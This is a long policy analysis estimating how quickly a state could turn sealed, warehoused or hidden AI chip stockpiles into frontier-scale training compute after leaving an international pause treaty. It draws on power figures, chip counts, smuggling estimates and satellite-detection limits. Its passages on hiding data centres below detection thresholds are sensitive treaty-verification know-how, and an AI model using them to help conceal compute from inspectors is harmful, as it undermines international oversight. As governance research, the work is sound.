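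In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout, whereas according to an industry report quoted by Lovely, the constraint is power delivery. A state with a stockpile already owns the chips, so how quickly it could use them depends on power. During a long pause, a data-centre owner would have good commercial reasons to sell its electricity allotment or rent the space to someone else. If an agreement required owners to do so, the time needed to bring a warehoused stockpile into use would move closer to the 150-day figure or beyond it.

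### Electricity for 100,000 and a million chips

Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites show how much power a stockpile needs. *Colossus 1* gives that site 276,000 H100-equivalents, mostly H100s and the similar H200s, on 340 MW. Colossus 2, with newer chips, has 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. Both power figures cover the computing equipment but not cooling and other overheads.

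| | Power per H100-equivalent | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly older chips (Colossus 1) | 1.23 kW | 123 MW | 1.23 GW |
| Newer chips (Colossus 2) | 0.85 kW | 85 MW | 0.85 GW |

The newer GB200 draws 1,200 W against the H100's 700 W but does more than twice as much arithmetic, so the same training compute needs about 30% less power. Ontiveros and colleagues count 200 MW of cooling for 110,000 GB200s, or about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, which supports the lower figure.

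A data center draws more power than its servers alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. If the two figures describe the same sites, a facility needs up to 1.5 times the power of its servers, and a million older H100-equivalents could need about 1.8 GW. A constant draw of one gigawatt exceeds San Francisco's peak demand, according to DonanımHaber's report on Colossus 2.

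A stockpile of 100,000 chips could fit in one existing site. A million would need several large sites or one of the biggest in the world. xAI avoided part of the wait for power by renting gas turbines and running them just across the border in Mississippi, where regulators allowed this for up to a year without a permit. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, about 460 MW of turbines were running or under construction in September 2025, six months after the project began. The turbine supplier did not expect to pass 1.1 GW until the second quarter of 2027. A government could waive permit requirements immediately, but it would still need to obtain the turbines.

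Later stockpiles may be harder to power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will hold two million chips and need 9 GW if past trends continue. That is 4.5 kW per chip, although each chip would also count as many H100-equivalents.

### The accumulation curve

The base-case formula generalises to any delay of d months before the first chips run and any steady bring-up of L months after it. Let r be the FLOP that each running chip delivers per month. At month t of the bring-up, N × (t − d) / L of the N chips are running. Multiplying by r gives the compute per month at that moment. The total so far is the area under this rising line, a triangle with base (t − d) and height rN(t − d) / L:

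total during bring-up = r × N × (t − d)² / (2L)

At the end of bring-up, when t = d + L, the total is rNL/2. From then on, every month adds rN:

total after bring-up = r × N × (t − d − L/2)

So the state is always d + L/2 months behind one whose chips all started at month zero. A month of delay before the first chips run costs a full month of output, but an extra month of steady bring-up costs only half. With a million chips, d = 1 and L = 4, the totals are:

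| End of month | Chips running | Compute added that month (FLOP) | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 1.25e26 | 1.25e26 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 3.75e26 | 5e26 |
| 4 | 750,000 | 6.25e26 | 1.1e27 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 8.75e26 | 2e27 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1e27 | 3e27 |

The total quadruples between months two and three because the number of running chips keeps growing. A two-week error in dating month zero therefore has a large effect early on. Starting half a month earlier raises the month-two total from 1.25e26 to 2.8e26 FLOP, but raises the month-six total by only about 17%.

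The curve counts each chip's compute from the moment it starts running, which assumes that early chips do useful training. If the state instead waits until the whole cluster is ready before it starts its main run, that run begins at month five and has done 1e27 FLOP by the end of month six, instead of 3e27. The state could avoid most of this loss by starting on the first chips and adding more whenever it restarts from a saved copy of the model. It could also use the early chips for experiments that it needs anyway.

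### When installation sets the pace

The base case gives every stockpile four months of bring-up regardless of its size. That makes sense for chips sealed in place, since each site has its own equipment and staff and all the sites can restart at once. For chips in a warehouse, the number that crews can install each month may be what matters. Call this installation capacity c. Until the stock runs out, the number of running chips is c × (t − d), and the total becomes

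r × c × (t − d)² / 2

The size of the stockpile, N, affects only the month in which installation ends, which is d + N/c. The next table uses an installation capacity of 250,000 H100-equivalents a month, the pace that the base case implies for a million chips.

| End of month | 250,000 chips (FLOP) | 1 million chips (FLOP) | 4 million chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25e26 | 1.25e26 | 1.25e26 |
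| 3 | 3.75e26 | 5e26 | 5e26 |
| 4 | 6.25e26 | 1.1e27 | 1.1e27 |
| 6 | 1.1e27 | 3e27 | 3.1e27 |
| 12 | 2.6e27 | 9e27 | 1.5e28 |

A state with four million chips instead of one million would have accumulated only 4% more training compute by the end of month six. The larger stockpile gives a clear advantage only later in the year. Other governments would therefore learn more about the first six months by counting trained crews and empty data halls that already have power than by counting chips.

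The same reasoning complicates Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's working data centres if the other cheated. To make that possible, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction, in the pre-deal proportions of 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. It argues that carrying out the threat would therefore leave China with a tenth of American compute.

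If both countries could install chips equally fast, a tenfold lead in stored chips would give the United States no lead in installed chips until China's store ran out. The United States might well install faster, but with nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, it would have few halls at home ready for the chips.

### A fast case and a slow case

The assumed pace of 250,000 chips a month is about three times the average at Colossus 2 and more than seven times xAI's pace for the second half of Colossus. A state might reach it by working at several sites in parallel. If it could install only 85,000 a month, the Colossus 2 pace, a million warehoused chips would yield about 1.1e27 FLOP by the end of month six, roughly a third of the base-case total. Installing a stockpile of 100,000 chips in four months would take only 25,000 a month, a pace one experienced company has already beaten.

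In the fast case, the state sealed its chips in place, prepared in secret and kept its staff. Power and cooling stay on, the first chips run after two weeks, and the rest follow within a month (d = 0.5, L = 1). In the slow case, a million chips are in warehouses and the buildings for them need fitting out. The five-month delay comes from Epoch's 150 days, and the twelve months of bring-up come from the pace at Colossus 2 (d = 5, L = 12).

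| End of month | Fast case (FLOP) | Base case (FLOP) | Slow case (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25e26 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1e27 | 1.25e26 | 0 |
| 3 | 2e27 | 5e26 | 0 |
| 6 | 5e27 | 3e27 | 4e25 |
| 12 | 1.1e28 | 9e27 | 2e27 |

After three months the fast case has four times the compute of the base case, but after twelve months it has only about a fifth more. The fast case is one month behind an immediate start, and the slow case is eleven months behind. Longer and shorter delays are possible. A state that had to build a new power supply could wait years, and one that had left some chips running on permitted work could divert those on the first day.

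The five-month base case is probably too slow for chips sealed in place, because most of that time would be spent on work those chips don't need. It is too fast for a million chips in a warehouse unless the state has several halls ready and crews to fill them. The base case is therefore a fair middle estimate for a mixed stockpile, but it shows little about how much the choice of storage matters.

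### The other side's restart

The countries that keep to the agreement may also need time to restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader must discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Under the paper's assumed costs and payoffs, both countries have reason to accept and keep the agreement as long as this window is at least 6.89 months.

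Catch-up takes 12 months at the start of the pause. It falls to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two, because both countries keep adding compute while they hold back their research. In the worked example, the leader restarts instantly and the agreement can last until month 18.9. If a restart takes three months, the average lag in the base case, the agreement can last only until about month seven, based on interpolation between Gan's values. In the slow case, a restart takes eleven months, and the catch-up time is too short from the first day.

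Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the chips in that model are never sealed. They keep doing safety research during the pause, so a leader could restart much faster than the base case suggests. If both countries had sealed their chips, the follower would also need time to bring its chips into use, and equal delays would roughly cancel out. The danger is greater if one country's chips sit in powered halls and the other's in a warehouse. If the fast case applied to the country that broke the agreement and the slow case to the country responding, the first would have ten more months of computing, even if both began on the same day.

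## How much compute would the state need?

How much compute a state would need after breaking out depends on its goal. It might want to repeat the final training run of a leading company's model, or it might need enough compute for the whole development effort, including the experiments that come before the final run. If it kept the weights of a strong model (the numbers that training adjusts), it could continue training that model, or it could put off training and run many copies of the model as AI researchers.

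The table compares these targets, with xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the main example. A chip-month is the compute one H100-equivalent performs in a month at the base-case rate, or 1e21 FLOP.

| What the state wants to do | FLOP | Chip-months |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat GPT-4's final run | 2e25 | 20,000 |
| Repeat Grok 4's final run | 5e26 | 500,000 |
| Pay for the whole effort behind a model of Grok 4's size | 2e27 to 5e27 | 2 to 5 million |
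| Continue training a kept model of that size | 1e25 to 5e26 | 10,000 to 500,000, or several times more |
| Run copies of a kept model as researchers | no fixed total | no fixed total |

### Repeating the final run

The final run produces the model a company releases. The usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2e25 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An H100 has about three times the performance of an A100, so at the base-case rate those chips would have done roughly 2.7e25 FLOP. The usual estimate therefore implies a utilization of about 30%, which is plausible for 2023.

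In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is 25 times the compute of GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, or about fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, someone should have trained a model with about 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026. Nobody is known to have done so, but developers publish very little, and for several models Epoch AI had to guess the training compute from benchmark scores.

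No public FLOP estimate seems to exist for the leading models of 2026. The best clue is the number of GPUs used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). These were Nvidia Blackwell chips, and 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 230,000 H100s. At the base-case rate, they would do 7e26 FLOP in three months and 1.4e27 in six. OpenAI has not said how long the run took, but about 1e27 FLOP seems a reasonable guess for the current frontier.

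The model trained with the most compute is often not the best one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's and still got a better model for many tasks, such as coding. Most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under 6e25 FLOP. A state that only wanted to match the best models of early 2025 might therefore need about a tenth of Grok 4's compute, provided it knew how their developers had trained them.

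A GPT-4-scale run is now small for a single site. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 of them a month, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A 1e27 FLOP run is still a heavy commitment for one company. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that it would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that committing about half of OpenAI's chips to one run for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", since the company also needs them to serve customers and run experiments. A government that had just broken a treaty would not need to reserve chips for customers.

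### Where an agreement leaves the frontier

An agreement would change which model counts as the frontier by the time of a breakout. It could freeze the frontier, let it rise slowly, or lower it.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), AI Futures Project describes a simple way to freeze the frontier. The US government would require AI companies to spend all their compute running existing models for customers, leaving none for training new ones. The largest training run before the pause would then remain the largest, and the state's target would stay around 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP. But companies could generate training data during the pause, and a state that broke out could use that data to train a better model with the same compute. AI Futures Project also warns that if governments had to arrange an international pause without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its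 GPUs for a time. That would create stockpiles of the kind discussed here.

If a deal allows supervised growth, the compute a state would need to gain a lead rises over time. One version of such a deal reserves 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Another lets companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The same group's Plan A holds back progress in methods but keeps adding chips. Forethought reads it as implying that total compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A state that left such a deal in 2035 would be competing with supervised models trained on far more than the 5e26 FLOP used for Grok 4, so repeating that run would give it no lead.

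The September 2026 pause proposal would lower the frontier by deleting the strongest models. A state that then repeated an ordinary 2025 training run would have the most capable model in the world. Whether that model would be dangerous depends on what it can do, regardless of what models others have.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training above 1e23 FLOP. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP need approval in advance, and inspectors can pause them. The draft doesn't lower the frontier of existing models, because people may keep using models from before the agreement, however much compute went into them, and may post-train them up to the 1e23 limit.

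MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits are so low. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can only measure those once a model exists, when it may be too late. Training compute is a rough substitute that regulators can estimate beforehand. However, nobody knows how much a dangerous model needs. Researchers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they can't reliably tell from that accuracy whether the model could, for example, do AI research. The formulas also assume that methods and data quality stay the same.

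Given that uncertainty, MIRI chose a limit below the compute used to train some models already in wide use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5e24, and a run at the 1e24 limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods will allow 1e24 FLOP to train a more capable model. The main argument for a higher limit is that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips doing a 1e26 run much more easily than 1,000 chips doing a 1e24 run, but MIRI gave this little weight.

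MIRI calls the result a gamble that 1e24 FLOP and the methods known before the agreement aren't enough to train superintelligence. If the gamble failed, the size of a stockpile would hardly matter. In the base case, 100,000 chips pass 1e24 FLOP about nine days after the first ones start. A breakout state would presumably aim much higher than 1e24 FLOP, since the treaty would still let it use stronger models than a run of that size could produce with old methods.

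### How long one run can last

In principle, a state with few chips could reach any of these totals by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense.

The reasoning is that better methods and better chips keep raising the value of an hour of training. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that lasts T years has to start T years before that date, with the methods and chips of the time. If progress multiplies the value of compute by e^g each year, the result is worth

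T × e^(−gT)

compared with other run lengths, and this is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch's median estimates are a threefold yearly gain from methods and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware, which multiply to about 4.05. The logarithm of 4.05 is 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch's median. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and on current trends the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027.

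In a single training run of 8.6 months, each chip can contribute at most 8.6e21 FLOP. Repeating Grok 4's run in that time would take at least 58,000 chips running throughout, and a 1e27 FLOP run would take twice as many. With 10,000 chips, a state could put at most 8.6e25 FLOP into one run, about four times GPT-4's training compute.

This limit is soft, because by the same formula a run twice as long as the best one still produces 74% as much value. Unlike a company, a breakout state can't swap its stockpile for newer chips, so only better methods would give it a reason to wait. With methods improving threefold a year, the best length rises to about 11 months. If the agreement's research restrictions had slowed that progress to 1.5-fold a year, the best length would be about two and a half years, and the state would probably worry more about sanctions or an attack on its data centres than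 about outdated methods.

Epoch also notes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way, which a state would want to do while it was still bringing its chips online.

### Paying for the experiments too

Anyone who repeats only the final run relies on somebody else's earlier experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of those experiments for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu converted the training FLOP of each company's released models into dollars, using assumed utilization and rental prices, and compared the result with the company's total spending on research compute. The table adds an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

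| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Total for each dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, trial runs and models the companies never released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that experiments need a lot of compute partly because researchers have to test whether a new method still works at large scale.

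These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu caution that experiments probably do less arithmetic per dollar, because chips sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. That caveat matters less for a stockpile, because a stockpile supplies chip time, and a chip reserved for an experiment isn't available for the main run even when it is idle. If the shares hold for a model of Grok 4's size, the whole effort would take as much chip time as doing 2.2e27 to 5.2e27 FLOP at the base-case rate.

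An estimate based on OpenAI's chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that about half went to research and training over the year. Assuming steady growth, OpenAI used an average of about 450,000 chips for research, which at the base-case rate comes to 5.4e27 FLOP in twelve months. OpenAI was working on several models at once, so this is an upper estimate for any one of them.

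A state that wanted to copy an existing model should need fewer experiments than the company that invented it, because it already knows what works. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found only weak support. Two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, devote a larger share of their compute to final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is only slightly larger. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess, and it drops to about 12% without that model. A state whose own companies trained frontier models before the agreement would be in a better position than either follower, since it would have its companies' records as well as the published research.

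### Data, staff and untested code

Some people object that even the full development total doesn't guarantee a capable model, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 supports them. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably lacked the time, experiments and high-quality data to apply its new post-training methods at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used them on a smaller model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best rival models. If OpenAI, the best-funded developer, couldn't turn more chips into a better model on schedule, a government starting from sealed hardware should expect trouble too.

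Data is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which needs many tasks that a program can score. A state could write and collect these tasks during the agreement, before using any chips, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing. Keeping staff ready would be harder, because engineers who haven't run a large job for five years would need to relearn much of the work, using new code whose bugs may show up only at full scale.

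How much to add for all this depends on the state. A state with an active industry of supervised training would already have the people and tools, and might need little more compute than the final run uses. A state that had never trained a frontier model could fail even with several times the compute in the table.

### Continuing from a kept model

The final-run target could instead be too high, because few states would start from nothing. A state could start from the weights of an existing model such as DeepSeek-V3, whose 685 billion parameters take up less than a terabyte in 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek published those weights, so no deletion order could remove every copy. Even inspectors who can seal a hall full of chips can't show that a government has no hidden disk with a model's weights on it.

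A state can save a very large amount of compute by starting from a model it kept. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently got about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. With new methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and developers could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

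Suppose a state kept a model that was trained with 5e26 FLOP, 1% of it in post-training. Tripling the post-training would take another 1e25 FLOP, or only 10,000 chip-months at the base-case rate. Tripling the pre-training would give a similar gain but take about 1e27 FLOP, a hundred times as much.

Post-training probably made up a small share of training compute only temporarily. One estimate that Epoch cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. Epoch expected such growth to last little more than a year, because by then post-training would take up a large share of training compute. If the kept model's 5e26 FLOP had been split evenly between pretraining and post-training, tripling its post-training would take another 5e26 FLOP, as much as repeating the whole run. So relative to the size of the original run, weights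 from 2024 would save the state much more compute than weights from late 2026, though the later model would be much better to begin with.

Post-training also uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of peak speed, and the appendix to their article assumes 1% to 10%. Both assumptions are for the H800, which has slower links between chips than the H100. At 10%, a chip delivers only 2.6e20 useful FLOP a month, so the 1e25 FLOP in the example would take about 39,000 chip-months instead of 10,000.

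### Running copies as researchers

If the model the state kept is good enough, the state might use most of its chips to run copies of it that look for better training methods and test them. It would later train a new model with whatever they found. In that case there is no compute target, because no fixed amount of compute would complete the research, though more chips would speed it up.

By a rough calculation, a stockpile of 100,000 H100s could run 250,000 copies of a model with 400 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 has. This assumes each copy writes 50 tokens a second, about ten times as fast as a person reads. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes, so the model would need 8e11 FLOP per token. At 10% utilization, an H100 would produce about 125 tokens a second, enough for 2.5 copies. Long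 inputs would reduce the number of copies considerably, as would setting aside chips for the copies' experiments.

How useful the copies would be depends on when the agreement froze the model. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole software engineering staff. Copies of a model frozen before then would assist the state's researchers but could not replace them.

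Chips may also limit the research more than the number of copies does, because new methods have to be tested on the same chips that run the copies. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the dispute over this. Sceptics say that research on better methods is short of compute, so many more AI researchers would mostly wait for results. Their opponents reply that smarter researchers get more out of each experiment, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 has come from using compute more efficiently.

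According to Forethought's critique of Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an AI-driven acceleration of research about five times faster. A hundred times as much would make it 25 times faster, so that a year of progress would take about two weeks. Speed therefore rises with roughly the 0.7th power of compute. By this estimate, a state with 100,000 chips would take about five times as long as one with a million to make the same progress, whereas an ordinary training run would take it ten times as long.

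Forethought doesn't explain how the AI Futures Project arrived at the figure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the group's forecasting tool, shows the kind of reasoning behind it. The model treats progress as the product of coding work, compute for experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Progress then speeds up only if the AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Measurements support some of the model's settings, and the rest are what the group calls "intuitive guesses". Its simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more chips arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, trusts the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would happen.

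The fivefold figure is therefore an informed guess, and it may be too high for large jumps in compute. A commenter on Forethought's article pointed out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, extra chips won't bring the first result any sooner. Another commenter argued that today's models learn difficult new skills only when developers retrain them, which takes far longer than generating ideas. On that view, hundreds of thousands of copies would still have to wait for the next training run before they became much better researchers.

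Under the 0.7 rule, a project's speed also falls by less than its compute does. A member of the Plan A team, commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, estimated that a secret project using undeclared chips would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The rule implies that it would be about 11 times slower. The team still gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being caught, partly because inspectors would also watch how people use the strongest legal models.

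The same applies to the early months of an open breakout. In the base case, a quarter of the chips are running at the end of month two. A training run would then proceed at a quarter of its final speed, but by the 0.7 rule AI-driven research would already be at nearly 40% of its full pace.

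## In which month would stockpiles of today's size reach that compute?

In the base case, a stockpile of a million H100-equivalents reaches 5e26 FLOP, the estimated compute of Grok 4's final run, at the end of month three. A stockpile of 100,000 takes until the end of month eight, and one of 10,000 takes almost four and a half years. Which of these is closest to a real country's case depends on how many chips it has. No government publishes a full count, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, satellite images and smuggling cases.

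### How many AI chips exist

The main makers of AI chips had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, Epoch takes the revenue the company reports each quarter, splits it between chip models using the company's commentary, and divides by estimated prices. For Google's TPUs, it uses the accounts of Broadcom, Google's supplier. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals span a factor of about two, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the base case uses 16-bit speed, but the ratio between two chips is usually about the same in either format.

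The total covers five makers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and doesn't subtract broken or retired chips. Epoch expects retirements to make little difference because recent sales are so much larger than older ones. Retirements would matter more during a long agreement, because large numbers of new chips would no longer be added to the stockpile.

The end-of-2025 figure is already well out of date. The first edition of Epoch AI's data, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, gave a total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, makers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, which probably explains most of the rise to 20.2 million.

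If shipments had stayed at 4.5 million a quarter, the total would have reached about 34 million by the end of September 2026, but shipments probably grew. Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. If quarterly shipments grew at the same rate, the total would be about 43 million. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, about twice what Google added in the last quarter of 2025. But they had barely grown in the first half of the year, so the total could be anywhere from about 34 million to 43 million.

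By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents. Google has around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If the five companies kept their share, they owned between 24 and 31 million by September 2026.

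These figures count chips by owner, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track which country they are in. American companies often build data centres abroad, so an American stockpile would be smaller than the companies' holdings by the number of chips they keep overseas.

### China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from the spring of 2026, adds up every route by which Chinese companies get chips.

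| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese makers, mainly Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A companion article instead estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

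China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own soil, roughly what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. This excludes the rented chips, which would not be in a Chinese stockpile. Many of those are in Southeast Asia, where the host government or the owner could cut off access on the day of a breakout.

Epoch's estimate for China looks much lower, at just over 5% of the world total, or about 1.1 million. This is mostly because Epoch counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for legal sales by the same three makers come to 1.16 million, which is close to Epoch's estimate. The smaller Chinese makers that ChinaTalk also counts, such as Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, add only about 200,000. The serious differences are over smuggled and rented chips, for which neither source has company accounts to work from.

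A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP is 1e15 FLOP). The reader didn't specify the numerical precision, but if the figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China.

A Chinese stockpile would probably provide less training compute than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. Excluding smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's list contains about 4.4 million chips, which together amount to less than 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A third of those chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls and which have about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. A training run on many weak chips has to pass more results between them for the same amount of arithmetic. ChinaTalk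 also doubts whether Chinese-made chips reach their advertised speeds. Those chips also use more electricity per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia supplies 170 MW to 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each, about two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2.

### Chips outside the count

An agreement could seal only the chips that inspectors know about. Smuggled chips are an obvious source of undeclared ones, since makers' sales records don't show where they ended up.

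Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch discounts the allegations for error, then scales them up on the assumption that the authorities and the press have noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, which gives about 530,000.

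The other calculation is based on sellers inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting estimate is about 700,000.

I put little weight on the exact median, because the assumed detection rate could be anything from 10% to 80% and Epoch based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

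ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower mainly because ChinaTalk assumes older chips. The two estimates are closer in physical chips, at about 470,000 for Epoch and 380,000 for ChinaTalk, but Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation. Both estimates also change as new information becomes public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

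Inspectors would then have to find whatever a state kept back. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that hidden data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings as small as the roughly 2,000 square metres it occupies, so it stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site of 100 fits inside a shipping container.

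The evidence for the 10,000-chip line is thin. It comes from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state tried to hide its sites, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. It puts a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster of about a million chips, the number whose owners nobody can trace from sales data.

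Unlike sealed chips, hidden chips can already be running at month zero, so they need no bring-up afterward. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would do 5e26 FLOP in five months, and the other side might not know that those months had begun.

### Months to each target

The table applies the base case to four stockpile sizes. The larger target, 5e27 FLOP, is the upper estimate for the whole development effort behind a model of Grok 4's size, and about five times the rough guess for today's largest final training run.

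| Stockpile (H100-equivalents) | Months to 5e26 FLOP | Months to 5e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53 | 503 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 53 |
| 1 million | 3 | 8 |
| 10 million | 1.6 | 3 |

Only the ratio of the target to the stockpile matters, so a tenfold larger target moves every date down one row. The real stocks fall in the lower half of the table:

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Months to 5e26 FLOP | Months to 5e27 FLOP |
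|---|---|---|---|
| China, legal Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips only | 1.1 million | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| China, everything on its own soil | 1.8 million | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| China, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| China, top of the 90% range | 4.8 million | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Five largest American owners, end of 2025 | 14 million | 1.5 | 2.7 |

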